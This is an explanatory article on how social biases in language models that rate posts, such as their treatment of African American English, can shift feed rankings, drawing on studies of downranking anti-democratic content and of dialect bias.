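# Bias in Language Models That Label Content, and Its Effect on Feed Ranking

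## How a language model's rating decides what a feed shows

A social media feed is a ranked list of posts. When someone opens Facebook, X or Bluesky, software picks a small number of posts from the millions available and puts them in order. Few people scroll far, so the order determines much of what they read. The order usually depends on predicted engagement, which is the chance that this person will like, share or answer a given post. Platforms and researchers now also use large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini) to judge the posts themselves. Given a post and instructions, the model returns a label or score, for instance for how toxic the post is. A model used this way is called a rating model, or rater. Its score can move the post up or down the feed, and on some platforms can lead to its removal.

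Researchers have documented social biases in these models for years and probably haven't found them all. How much such a bias matters depends on what happens to the score after the model produces it.

### From codebook to place in the feed

Suppose a woman in a small American city learns that a court has rejected a batch of postal votes and posts, "The judge threw out our ballots again. Nobody leaves that courthouse until every vote is counted." She means a sit-in. The post and the numbers below are invented, but working systems go through much the same steps.

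Before a model can rate the post, someone has to write a codebook, which defines a concept and explains how to score a text for it. In this example, the concept is support for partisan violence, one of eight anti-democratic attitudes that political scientists study, and the scale runs from 0 (no support) through 2 (a veiled threat) to 4 (an open call to attack). An engineer puts the codebook and the post into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and asks for a single number. The model doesn't have the author's name, her earlier posts or the news from the courthouse unless the prompt includes them. It returns a 2, perhaps because "nobody leaves" could also be a hostage-taker's threat.

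The number then enters the ranking. AT Protocol's *MySky*, a description of an open feed that runs on Bluesky, lays out the usual stages. The system first gathers candidates from the accounts a user follows, the subjects that user has liked before and whatever is popular. It scores each candidate on one or more attributes, combines the scores into one number with adjustable weights, and finally reshuffles the list a little so that no single author fills it. X's feed is similar in outline. In the description that X (2026) published with its code, a model predicts the probability of each thing a user might do with a post, and the engagement score is the sum

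score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action),

with negative weights for unwelcome actions such as blocking or reporting. Say that a given reader has a 10% chance of liking the courthouse post, a 3% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of reporting it, and that the weights are 1, 10 and −100. The engagement score is then 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.30. The simplest way to bring in the rating is to subtract a penalty, here 0.05 for each point.

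| Post | Engagement score | Rating | Final score | Place without rating | Place with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician hints that rivals deserve a beating | 0.42 | 3 | 0.27 | 1 | 3 |
| Local election results | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 2 | 1 |
| Courthouse post | 0.30 | 2 | 0.20 | 3 | 5 |
| Recipe | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 4 | 2 |
| Football score | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 5 | 4 |
| Bus timetable | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 6 | 6 |

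The courthouse post drops from third place to fifth. If the rater had returned a 0, the post would have risen to second, because the politician's clip falls below it, so the mistaken rating lowers the post by three places. The author loses exposure, because the number of people who see her post depends on its position. The size of the loss also depends on the penalty, which a person chose. At a tenth of the weight, the same wrong rating would leave the post in third place.

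### What came before, and what is different

Automatic scoring of posts is much older than this. A platform that wanted toxicity scores used to have people label many thousands of comments, then train a classifier to predict the labels from the wording. Google's Perspective API is the best known of these classifiers. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, also released about two million comments from a defunct commenting platform, with human annotations for toxicity and mentions of identities. Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Its stated reason for the shutdown is that AI has evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

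An older classifier learns a concept from labelled examples, so a team that wants to measure something new, such as support for partisan violence, has to collect new labels and train again. With a language model, the team rewrites the codebook instead, which may take an afternoon. Language models are also supposed to handle satire and changing slang better than older classifiers, which often failed on both.

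Bias is harder for outsiders to trace in a language model than in a classifier trained on a published set of labelled comments. Outsiders can examine the comments, and Jigsaw's data includes identity annotations so that researchers can test whether merely mentioning a group raises a toxicity score. Whatever leads a language model to label "nobody leaves" as a threat is spread across training text that companies seldom release. But a company can also train a language model on human labels. Meta has done so with its reviewers' past decisions, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), and a model trained that way may well pick up the reviewers' errors along with their skill.

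### Errors, biases and the numbers that summarise them

To decide whether the 2 is a mistake, researchers compare it with a reference label, a human label that they treat as correct when they test a rater. If trained labellers gave the courthouse post a 0, and the system flags every post rated 2 or higher, the rater has produced a false alarm, which is a flag on a harmless post. The opposite error is a miss, a post that the rater should have flagged but did not.

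Reference labels are treated as correct, but they can change when the people who produce them change their practice. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated share of Instagram views that were of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to new training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples.

Any rater makes errors, and random errors affect every group of authors about equally. A bias is a systematic shift in ratings linked to a feature, such as dialect, that should not affect them. This definition leaves open whether the shift is unfair. A bias is known once somebody has named the feature and compared ratings with and without it. Until then the bias is unknown, but it still affects ratings. For example, a rater might add a point to every post that borrows the cadence of a sermon, when no tester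 has thought to check for this. The unknown bias would lower those posts in the feed just as a known one would.

Published tests of raters mostly report an agreement statistic, a single number that measures how closely the rater's labels match the reference labels, or how closely human labellers agree with one another.

F1 suits yes-or-no flags. Suppose that 10 of 100 posts deserve a flag according to the reference labels, and the rater flags 12 posts, 8 of them correctly. It has then made 4 false alarms and missed 2 posts. Its precision (the share of its flags that are right) is 8/12, and its recall (the share of deserving posts that it flagged) is 8/10. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, or 2×8 / (2×8 + 4 + 2) = 0.73. It does not count the 86 posts that the rater correctly left unflagged.

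Spearman's rho measures how closely two rankings agree. Suppose people rank five posts from least to most hostile, and the rater gives the same order but swaps the top two. Rho is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a post's two ranks and n is the number of posts, so here it is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A rater that scored every post one point too high would still have a rho of 1, because rho depends only on the order.

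Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, to check whether human labellers agree among themselves. For example, two people label four posts as threatening or not. They agree on three (one "yes", two "no") and split on the fourth, so they disagree on 25% of the posts. If their eight labels, three "yes" and five "no", were paired at random, about 54% of the pairs would disagree. Alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.54, or roughly 0.53. A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With so few labels, chance accounts for a good part of the three matches.

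All of these numbers average over the whole test set. The F1 score in the example would be 0.73 whether the four false alarms were spread among many kinds of authors or all fell on members of one congregation.

### Removal, downranking and selection

When a model wrongly flags a post, the kind of harm to the post's author depends on what the platform does with the rating. If the platform removes the post, nobody can read it, but the author can usually find out and object. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that users can still appeal when it acts on their content or account.

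Downranking means moving a post lower in a feed without removing it. The post loses only part of its audience, but this is much harder to notice than removal. People can still see their downranked posts on their own pages, and if few others respond, they can't tell whether the post was penalized or it was just a quiet evening. An appeal process is of little use to them because they don't know a decision was made.

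Selection is even harder to contest, because nearly every post is left out. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by asking them to pick the best ten posts from batches of 100 real ones. The test was repeated 100 times for each of 54 combinations of model, platform and prompt. No single omission looks like an error, and a pattern emerged only in the aggregate. In the Twitter/X sample, right-leaning authors had written 43.4% of the posts and left-leaning authors 17.9%, yet all three models over-represented left-leaning authors in their picks, although they saw only the text of the posts.

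The effect was small, with political leaning accounting for about 1.3% of the variance, and no individual author could have detected it. Two other language models estimated the authors' leanings, but they could not place more than a third of the authors. Part of the tilt may also come from subject matter, because the models studied favoured news over posts about daily life. Newer models have since replaced all three of them.

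### Who uses such ratings now

Meta has gone furthest in using language models to remove content. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside moderation firms and more on new AI systems. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes these systems as built on large language models. Meta said they would take over enforcement only where they had consistently outperformed its existing methods in tests. People would still write the policies and make the final decision when users appeal the disabling of their accounts.

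In June the Financial Times reported that language models were handling about half of the review requests at Meta that used to go to people, and that Meta wanted the share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the change to 2025, while the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) dates it to 2026. The later date is almost certainly right, because Meta wrote in March 2026 that it had begun to deploy the systems. The figure covers only work that human reviewers used to do, not all moderation, much of which Meta had automated long before.

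According to heise online, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for content moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Bias tests on Gemini reveal little about Muse Spark. Meta also plans to use AI to help estimate how much violating content remains on its platforms, but if the measuring model and the enforcing model miss the same content, the estimate will miss it too. An insider quoted in the Financial Times story complained that the models still remove or quietly hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for the pace of the rollout. Meta rejects the criticism. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urges the company to publish its test results.

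Elon Musk, who owns X, announced in October 2025 that Grok, the model made by his company xAI, would take over the ranking of posts, and by November it was ordering both of the platform's main feeds, as Pagan and colleagues recount. But the ranker in the code that X released in May 2026 is not a rater in the sense used here, because it isn't given a codebook. It uses Grok's architecture to predict fifteen kinds of action, from likes to reports, based on a user's past behaviour. A separate service called Grox rates posts, classifying them for spam, topic and policy breaches. The developer Mehmet Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, found that Grox also gives posts a quality score and a "slop score". The release does not include the prompts or prove how the live feed uses the results.

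Since then the two parts seem to have become connected. Peter Mick, an X user who reviews each code release with Claude's help, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* in early December 2026 that the ranking code now looks up labels from a Grok spam check. A post labelled as fishing for replies gets no credit for the replies X predicts it will receive, and a post labelled as an insult never reaches the main feed of people who do not follow its author. The public code omits one switch, so Mick could not confirm that the rule on replies is live. If this one user's reading is right, a language model's label can now decide whether strangers see a post at all.

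Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at a Hamburg media institute, had pointed out in January, in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, that earlier versions of the code contained measurements by party that anyone could read, whereas any slant in the new system is inside a trained model.

Bluesky users have more say in what their feeds show. The company's app Attie, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, builds a feed from a description in ordinary language. The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) covered its invitation-only launch in March. According to Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant*, a coding agent builds the feed, so Claude may well write the selection rules without rating individual posts. In October the app was still experimental but could also make games and polls, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Bluesky's Attie AI Now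 Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites*.

MySky is closer to the courthouse example. By default, it gives equal weight to a post's predicted engagement and to how constructive the post is. It had more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026. AT Protocol listed a language-model scorer as "coming soon". The scorer would take a post and a prompt and return a number.

Suppose that many people where the woman lives phrase things as she does, and that the rater scores this phrasing two points too high every time. Each author loses a few places in the feed and puts it down to luck. The error barely changes the agreement statistics, because her neighbours wrote only a handful of the test posts. Her community could then become less visible in a public conversation because the rater misreads its speech, without anyone knowing.

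## The case for ranking feeds with language-model ratings

A platform could avoid this risk by keeping language models out of its ranking. Supporters of such ratings answer that the feed would still favour some posts, because some rule has to decide which come first. Ranking by predicted likes and replies favours posts that provoke them. Even a reverse-chronological feed, which puts the newest post at the top, favours people who post often.

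Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) make this argument most fully in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. In their view, every feed already has a position on democratic attitudes, and on every other social value, built into it, whether or not its designers intended it. Engineers optimise for engagement largely because they can measure it through records of clicks, while no similar record shows when people come to trust their neighbours less. Facebook once surveyed users on whether posts were good or bad for the world, but surveys cover far too few posts to rank a feed.

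There is good evidence that engagement ranking has its own slant. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking by comparing it with a reverse-chronological feed. The engagement ranking amplified hostility towards the other political side by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) and anger by 0.47, or 0.75 among political posts alone. The political posts it chose also left readers feeling worse about the other side.

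Language models give designers a way to rank feeds for a different goal. Social scientists have long needed codebooks precise enough for different people to apply in the same way, and that precision also makes a codebook usable as a prompt. A designer who ranks posts with such a prompt has to write down the value the feed should serve, and anyone who disagrees can read the codebook and propose a different one. Jia and colleagues call a ranking target built this way a "societal objective function."

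The argument has some force even against the worry about bias, because a critic can compare the number a model gives a post with human judgement. The side effects of ranking for clicks are harder to check this way. But a critic who reads the word "exaggeration" in a codebook still doesn't know what the model treats as exaggeration.

### From eight attitudes to a score

Jia and colleagues chose democratic attitudes as the value to test. They took their measure from a study by Jan Voelkel and co-authors, who had tried 25 interventions on 32,059 people to see which would reduce anti-democratic attitudes. The measure has eight parts. The right-hand column lists what a rater should look for, according to the codebook.

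| Attitude | Meaning | Signs in a post |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | Partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain | Such support; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violent tactics against the other side | Such support; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
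| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to overlook undemocratic conduct to get one's own side elected | Such support; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working with the other party | Name-calling or words that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Name-calling or words that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
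| Social distance | Reluctance to have personal contact with the other side | Words that increase distrust, hate or prejudice; emotion or exaggeration; events that damage communities |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Scepticism about facts that favour the other party's view | Partial facts, or a political stance on a disputed issue; emotion or exaggeration |

Voelkel and co-authors measured people's attitudes by asking them questions. Jia and colleagues adapted this approach to posts by rating how far each post would promote each of eight attitudes in its audience. Each rating is 1 for no sign of the attitude, 2 for some or 3 for a strong presence, so a post's total is between 8 and 24.

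Two members of the research team labelled 405 posts this way, and their totals agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .895. The posts came from public Facebook pages in political categories, such as politicians, parties and government bodies, in January 2023. The reference labels therefore cover how people and organisations who do politics in public write, and we can learn little from them about how residents of a small town write when they are angry about their ballots.

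Emotion or exaggeration appears in all eight rows, and the scoring rules give it a good deal of weight. Suppose a rater finds exaggeration in "nobody leaves" but no other sign in the post by the woman from the courthouse. Under the rules in Jia and colleagues' prompts, exaggeration alone is enough for a 2 on six of the eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence. Her total would be at least 14, compared with 8 for a post with none of the signs. Jia and colleagues warn that anger may be a fitting response to injustice and that protest is part of politics. They propose balancing several values in the ranking, which could reduce the penalty for an angry post but would not change its rating.

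### What a reordered feed did to its readers

Before using a language model, Jia and colleagues tested whether ranking by these scores would have any effect even if careful people assigned them. For Study 1, in March 2023, they recruited 1,380 Americans who identified with or leaned towards one of the two main parties and randomly assigned them to seven groups. Six groups read 60 real political posts in a mock feed, and the seventh saw no feed. Afterwards everyone rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, which the researchers reversed so that higher numbers meant more animosity.

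Participants whose feed ranked posts by engagement averaged 78.7, and those whose feed put the most anti-democratic posts at the bottom averaged 73.3. That gap is a quarter of the typical spread of the answers (a Cohen's d of 0.25), which researchers usually call a small effect. Replacing the anti-democratic posts with pro-democratic ones gave a d of 0.20. The effects came mainly from people with weak party ties and did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. None of the feeds changed participants' support for undemocratic practices.

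Hiding the posts behind content warnings worked less well (d = 0.18, not statistically significant), and people who saw the warnings were much more likely to feel that the platform threatened free speech. Downranking and replacement did not raise this concern. This favours downranking, but the difference may be partly because readers can't tell when a post has been moved, whereas a warning is visible.

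A reverse-chronological feed reduced animosity compared with the engagement feed (d = 0.23), and its difference from downranking was negligible. This result most weakens the case for ratings. Participants who saw no feed had the lowest animosity, at 70.1. Jia and colleagues accept that engagement ranking may be the greatest risk. They defend ratings because platforms prefer to curate, and a rated feed lets them do so without the added animosity. However, a chronological feed avoids rater bias because it has no rater. On this experiment alone, the case for ratings depends on how valuable curation is.

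### Whether GPT-4 could replace the coders

No research team can label every post on a platform by hand, so Study 2 tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could apply the same codebook. Jia and colleagues wrote one prompt for each attitude, asking for a rating from 1 to 3 and a reason. They refined the prompts on 205 of the labelled posts and tested them on the other 200. On the total score, GPT-4 and the coders ordered the posts similarly (Spearman's rho of .75), and their totals differed by 1.2 points on average. Their agreement was less consistent on single attitudes.

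| Attitude | Alpha between the two coders | Alpha between GPT-4 and the coders | Accuracy of GPT-4 | F1 of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | .889 | .806 | .905 | .711 |
| Undemocratic practices | .798 | −.093 | .725 | .303 |
| Partisan violence | .697 | .730 | .900 | .865 |
| Undemocratic candidates | .798 | .321 | .975 | .496 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | .810 | .689 | .890 | .561 |
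| Social distrust | .775 | .608 | .790 | .611 |
| Social distance | .807 | .685 | .775 | .551 |
| Biased evaluation of facts | .756 | .507 | .560 | .515 |

Accuracy, the share of posts on which GPT-4 gave exactly the coders' rating, averaged .815. A program that always answered 1 would have scored .792, because the coders gave a 1 in 79.2% of cases. F1, which is harder to inflate that way, averaged .577. GPT-4 cannot have answered 1 every time, because its totals tracked the coders' totals. But while agreement was good on the total, it was poor on some of the parts.

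The evidence is weakest for the two attitudes that concern democracy most directly, support for undemocratic practices and support for undemocratic candidates. For each, the coders gave 99% of the test posts a 1, so only about two of the 200 posts showed any sign of the attitude. Two posts are too few to estimate how often a model would miss a call to ignore an election result.

The test does show that GPT-4 raised many false alarms. Its accuracy of .725 on undemocratic practices means that it got 55 of the 200 posts wrong. Only about two posts deserved more than a 1, so at least 53 of those errors must have been ratings that were too high.

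The wording of the prompt may explain many of them. Under its rules, a post gets a 2 if it does not support undemocratic practices but contains name-calling or emotion. The coders gave nearly every post a 1, so they almost certainly did not apply that rule as written. If GPT-4 did, it was following the instructions. The prompt also gives no score for a post that calmly supports an undemocratic practice without insults or exaggeration. A newer model would probably follow the instructions more closely than GPT-4 did, and for that reason might not agree with the coders any better.

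Jia and colleagues reply that attitudes so rare in the data contribute little to the total, and so do little damage to the ranking. That is true of their sample, but posts about rejecting the result would be far more common during a disputed vote count, and a platform would then be relying on the two ratings with the weakest evidence.

In Study 3, which had 558 new participants, Jia and colleagues tested a version of the mock feed ranked by GPT-4's ratings. Average animosity was 69.3 among people who saw this version, 69.0 among those who saw the version ranked by the coders' ratings, and 74.8 among those who saw the engagement feed. Compared with the engagement feed, the effect sizes were 0.25 for the model and 0.27 for the coders. The model's errors therefore made almost no difference to readers' animosity. Time spent on the feed did not differ detectably, so in this setting the change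 did not seem to reduce engagement.

### A field experiment on X

A mock feed made up entirely of politics exposes people to more political content than they would usually see, and they read it only once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to people's own feeds. *Science* published the final version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

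The team worked without access to X's systems. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of posts before it appeared on screen and sent it to the researchers' server. A small classifier there picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and faster model than GPT-4, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post, one per attitude. A post counted as anti-democratic if at least four of the answers were yes. The server sent back the reordered batch, with a delay of about three seconds when the feed first opened.

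The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, and 1,256 users of X completed it. For the first three days, nobody's feed changed. Then, in one arm, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and it moved posts with higher scores further. In the other arm, it inserted extra flagged posts. Each arm had a control group whose feed order was unaltered. Jia told Northeastern University that the team did not remove any posts because doing so could raise censorship concerns. Participants in the first arm could still find the downranked posts if they scrolled far enough, but they saw 91% fewer of them than their control group did.

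On the day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, on the 100-point thermometer. People who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate such shifts with roughly three years of change in American partisan feeling. But the 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-degree difference runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer flagged posts, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers detected no loss of engagement, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

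This result strengthens the case in one respect. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found that switching people to a chronological feed did not reduce polarization, so although chronological order and downranking performed equally well in the mock feed, they may not in ordinary use. The comparison is loose because the platforms and elections were different. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, similarly argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025) that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while targeting hostility has a measurable effect. On the same page, Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo adds that the participants were volunteers using X in a web browser during an unusually heated season, and that nobody knows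 how long the effect lasts.

There is less evidence that the ratings themselves were accurate. Piccardi and colleagues tested the filter for political posts against 300 posts labelled by people, and it did well (F1 of .913). For the eight attitudes, they relied on the earlier validation by Jia and colleagues. That study had included GPT-3.5 as a check, and on the total score GPT-3.5 matched the coders about as well as GPT-4 did. On partisan violence, however, its alpha was .356, compared with .730 for GPT-4, and on undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates its agreement with the coders was close to chance. The field experiment also replaced the three-point ratings with yes-or-no answers, gave the model up to ten posts at a time, and used posts from X rather than Facebook pages. The high agreement in the earlier study makes good performance in the field experiment plausible but does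 not demonstrate it.

The threshold of four attitudes also affects which posts get flagged. Piccardi and colleagues found that the attitudes tended to appear in clusters. Support for undemocratic practices, for violence and for undemocratic candidates went together, and so did partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts. A post that shows all four attitudes in the second cluster is flagged, but one that shows only the three in the first is not. A post that backs violence will often insult the other side as well and so reach the threshold, but a calm, polite argument for ignoring a court ruling might not. In practice the rater was probably better at finding hostility between parties than opposition to democracy. This is a minor flaw in an experiment on partisan animosity, but a platform that told its users it was downranking anti-democratic speech would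 be overstating what the rater does.

### Ranking by other values

If the method works for one value, designers could offer several and let people choose among them. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a browser extension that reorders a person's feed by values the person picks. According to *The Ranking Effect* (2025), the extension lists 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Letting people choose answers one objection to the approach used by Jia and colleagues, that researchers or companies decide what counts as a good post.

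A language model that rates posts for a chosen value may not recognise that value when it appears. As a supplementary check, the *Alexandria* team showed three language models a person's ordinary feed and the reordered one, and asked which had been ranked by the chosen values. The models picked correctly 71.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a judge that learned from much the same text as the rater may share its blind spots. If both mistake sermon-like prose for wisdom, the check will give a good result despite the error. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a better test, a preregistered experiment in which people try to tell a feed ranked by a basic human value from their usual one. The experiment uses posts from participants' own feeds because people may miss the subtext of posts from outside their usual circles. A model that has to rate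 everybody's posts may miss subtext for the same reason.

Stating a value in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model acts on it for the intended reason. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) gave three language models the same prompt stating a social goal and found the same pattern in each. In artificial cases where an item's topic conflicted with its partisan leaning, the researchers could identify which cue a model followed but not why it gave that cue more weight.

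A much larger field trial suggests more modest benefits. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative ranking algorithms, which altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Active use fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X, while reports of negative experiences went up. These results are averages over five different algorithms, so they don't show how well language-model ratings work in particular, but they suggest that better ranking brings real but small gains over months of ordinary use. If the average gain for readers is small, the harm from ratings that treat some authors badly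 could more easily outweigh it.

### Equal effects on readers and unequal errors on authors

Both lines of research offer some reassurance about partisan bias, though they don't show that the raters treated both parties fairly. Jia and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties in how their feeds affected animosity, and the *Science* version of the field experiment reports "no detectable differences across party lines". These findings compare Democrats and Republicans who read the feeds, whereas the rater judged the people who wrote the posts.

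An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that each party's supporters write 1,000 political posts, of which 300 are hostile and 700 harmless. The rater catches 270 of the hostile posts on each side. It also wrongly flags 35 harmless posts by supporters of party A and 140 by supporters of party B, perhaps because B's supporters write more bluntly. Every reader sees 90% less hostility from either side, so readers in both parties may well warm to their opponents by the same two degrees. But a harmless post by a supporter of party B is four times as likely to lose exposure as one by a supporter of party A. This barely affects the thermometer scores, because readers' feelings towards the other party don't depend much on harmless posts they never saw.

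The finding about readers is weaker than "equal effects" suggests. Two-thirds of the participants in the field experiment were Democrats, and the estimate of the overall effect was uncertain enough that the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference between the parties.

Before the intervention in the field experiment, the rater flagged 34.3% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 28.5% of those in Democrats' feeds. These figures don't establish the cause of the difference. X may have shown Republicans more hostile material, the rater may have overestimated the hostility of one side's idiom, or both. The reader's party also doesn't identify the author's, since feeds carry posts from both sides. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to label a sample of posts by hand and compare the rater's misses and false alarms by the author's party. Piccardi and colleagues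 report effects by the reader's party but give no error rates by the author's.

Party is also only the most obvious way to divide authors. A rater that treats Democrats and Republicans evenly could still misread young people, churchgoers or speakers of a regional dialect within each party. Jia and colleagues warn, when discussing the risks of their own method, that language models encode known biases and may have "a variety of biases that are not yet understood". They give the example of a model that struggles to recognise anti-democratic speech from one community because it has a poor grasp of the sentiment in that community's language. They recommend that anyone who uses such ratings on real feeds monitor them closely.

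In their example, the model misses the community's hostile posts, which would keep their place in the feed while similar posts from elsewhere sank. The courthouse post shows the opposite error, a false alarm. A model that interprets a community's language poorly could easily make both errors.

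## The case that ratings depend on who seems to be speaking

People's wording often reveals where they grew up, how old they are and whom they spend time with, so a rater that sees only the text of a post could still favour some authors over others. Critics of language-model ratings argue that the score depends partly on who seems to be speaking. If they are right, two people can make the same point and have their posts ranked differently in the feed.

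Researchers check for this with a matched-pair test. They write two versions of a text that have the same meaning but differ in one cue about the speaker, then compare the ratings. The woman who posted about the courthouse wrote, "Nobody leaves that courthouse until every vote is counted." In African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, she might have written, "Ain't nobody leavin' that courthouse till every vote get counted." The double negative and the verb without an "-s" follow the grammar of AAE, and neither makes the sentence more of a threat. If a model labels the first version toxic in 20 of 100 trials and the second in 29, the gap is 0.29 − 0.20, or +0.09.

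Researchers average the difference in ratings over many matched pairs, because a single word might cause the difference in any one pair. Both versions in a pair have the same content, so a consistent difference must come from the wording. In a collection of real posts, the difference could also come from the topics, since speakers of African American English (AAE) and other people may write about different things.

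### One message in two dialects

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) collected more than 4 million yes-or-no judgements from 19 models. The models came from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, and included GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

For the dialect experiment, Törnberg prepared 35 pairs of texts in AAE and Standard American English. Fifteen pairs were short self-introductions, and 20 were confrontational or frustrated messages. The AAE versions used nine documented features of the dialect, such as "ain't", "gon'" for the future and leaving out "is" (as in "he late"). Each model received the texts in batches of ten, with the dialects mixed and unlabelled, and answered one question about each text.

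Törnberg asked two of the questions only about the messages, and these two resemble the judgments a feed's rater makes. Changing the dialect from standard to AAE made 18 of the 19 models call messages toxic more often, with a mean increase of 9.1 percentage points across all 19. It made all 19 more likely to find anger in the messages, with a mean increase of 15.3 points.

In the other experiment, Törnberg changed only a first name. The texts were 211 bland introductions, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The models answered 39 questions about the person's character, abilities and prospects. Most of the effects were far smaller than those of dialect. Eighteen models rated people with names common among Black Americans as more aggressive than people with typically white names, but the mean gap was only +0.012. The difference was statistically significant in just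 one model after Törnberg corrected for the large number of tests. Some effects went against stereotypes, such as eighteen models rating people with Arab names as less angry.

Most name effects on hireability favoured minorities. All 19 models rated people with Arab names (+0.076) and Black names (+0.031) as more hireable than people with white names. Asian names had a similar advantage in 17 models, while Hispanic names showed no clear pattern. The table compares the mean gaps for Black names with those for dialect.

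| Question about the text or its author | Black name compared with white name | AAE compared with standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.009 | −0.774 |
| Educated speaker | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| Hireable | +0.031 | −0.305 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | −0.148 |
| Poor | +0.005 | +0.078 |

A model that slightly prefers Darnell to Scott as a job candidate may thus mark Darnell down heavily if he introduces himself in AAE. Törnberg suspects developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. The difference between names and dialect also matters for feeds, because a platform can leave an author's name out of the prompt but can't remove the author's dialect without rewriting the post.

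The largest gaps in the table, those for professional tone, are the easiest to dispute. Many people use "professional tone" to mean something like standard English, so a model that answers "no" for AAE may be applying that convention. Törnberg replies that nothing in the dialect itself justifies the penalty, which is linguistically correct but doesn't settle what "professional" meant in the question. The same defence doesn't work for toxicity, because writing "gon'" instead of "going to" doesn't make a message more toxic.

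The evidence on toxicity and anger is thinner, resting on 20 pairs of messages. The anger gap was statistically significant in nine of the 19 models, and Törnberg gives no such count for toxicity. Eighteen of the 19 models agreed, but the models are not 19 independent tests, because they all rated the same 20 pairs and probably were trained on much of the same text. Rating both dialects in one batch may also have increased the difference, and a platform that rates posts in batches would create the same condition. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size could well be different for other messages.

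The effect also varies widely between models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the extreme case. It almost never inferred that the writer was a drug user from self-introductions in standard English, but it did so for 27% of the same introductions in African American English.

### Real tweets and stated identities

Okpala and Cheng (2025) used real tweets in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They had language models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate-speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. A company might do the same because a small classifier costs much less to run than a language model. The classifiers assigned AAE tweets to categories such as hate, abuse and racism more often than tweets in standard English, and they raised more false alarms on AAE. The bias can therefore remain after a company replaces the language model, because the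 classifier has already learned from its labels.

Real tweets, unlike matched pairs, can differ in content as well as dialect. The AAE tweets may have contained more insults, which would make a higher rate of "abuse" labels partly correct. The false-alarm rate is better evidence because it counts only tweets with a harmless reference label. But if the people who assigned those labels were too quick to call AAE offensive, some of the models' false alarms would be counted as correct, and the measured bias would be too small.

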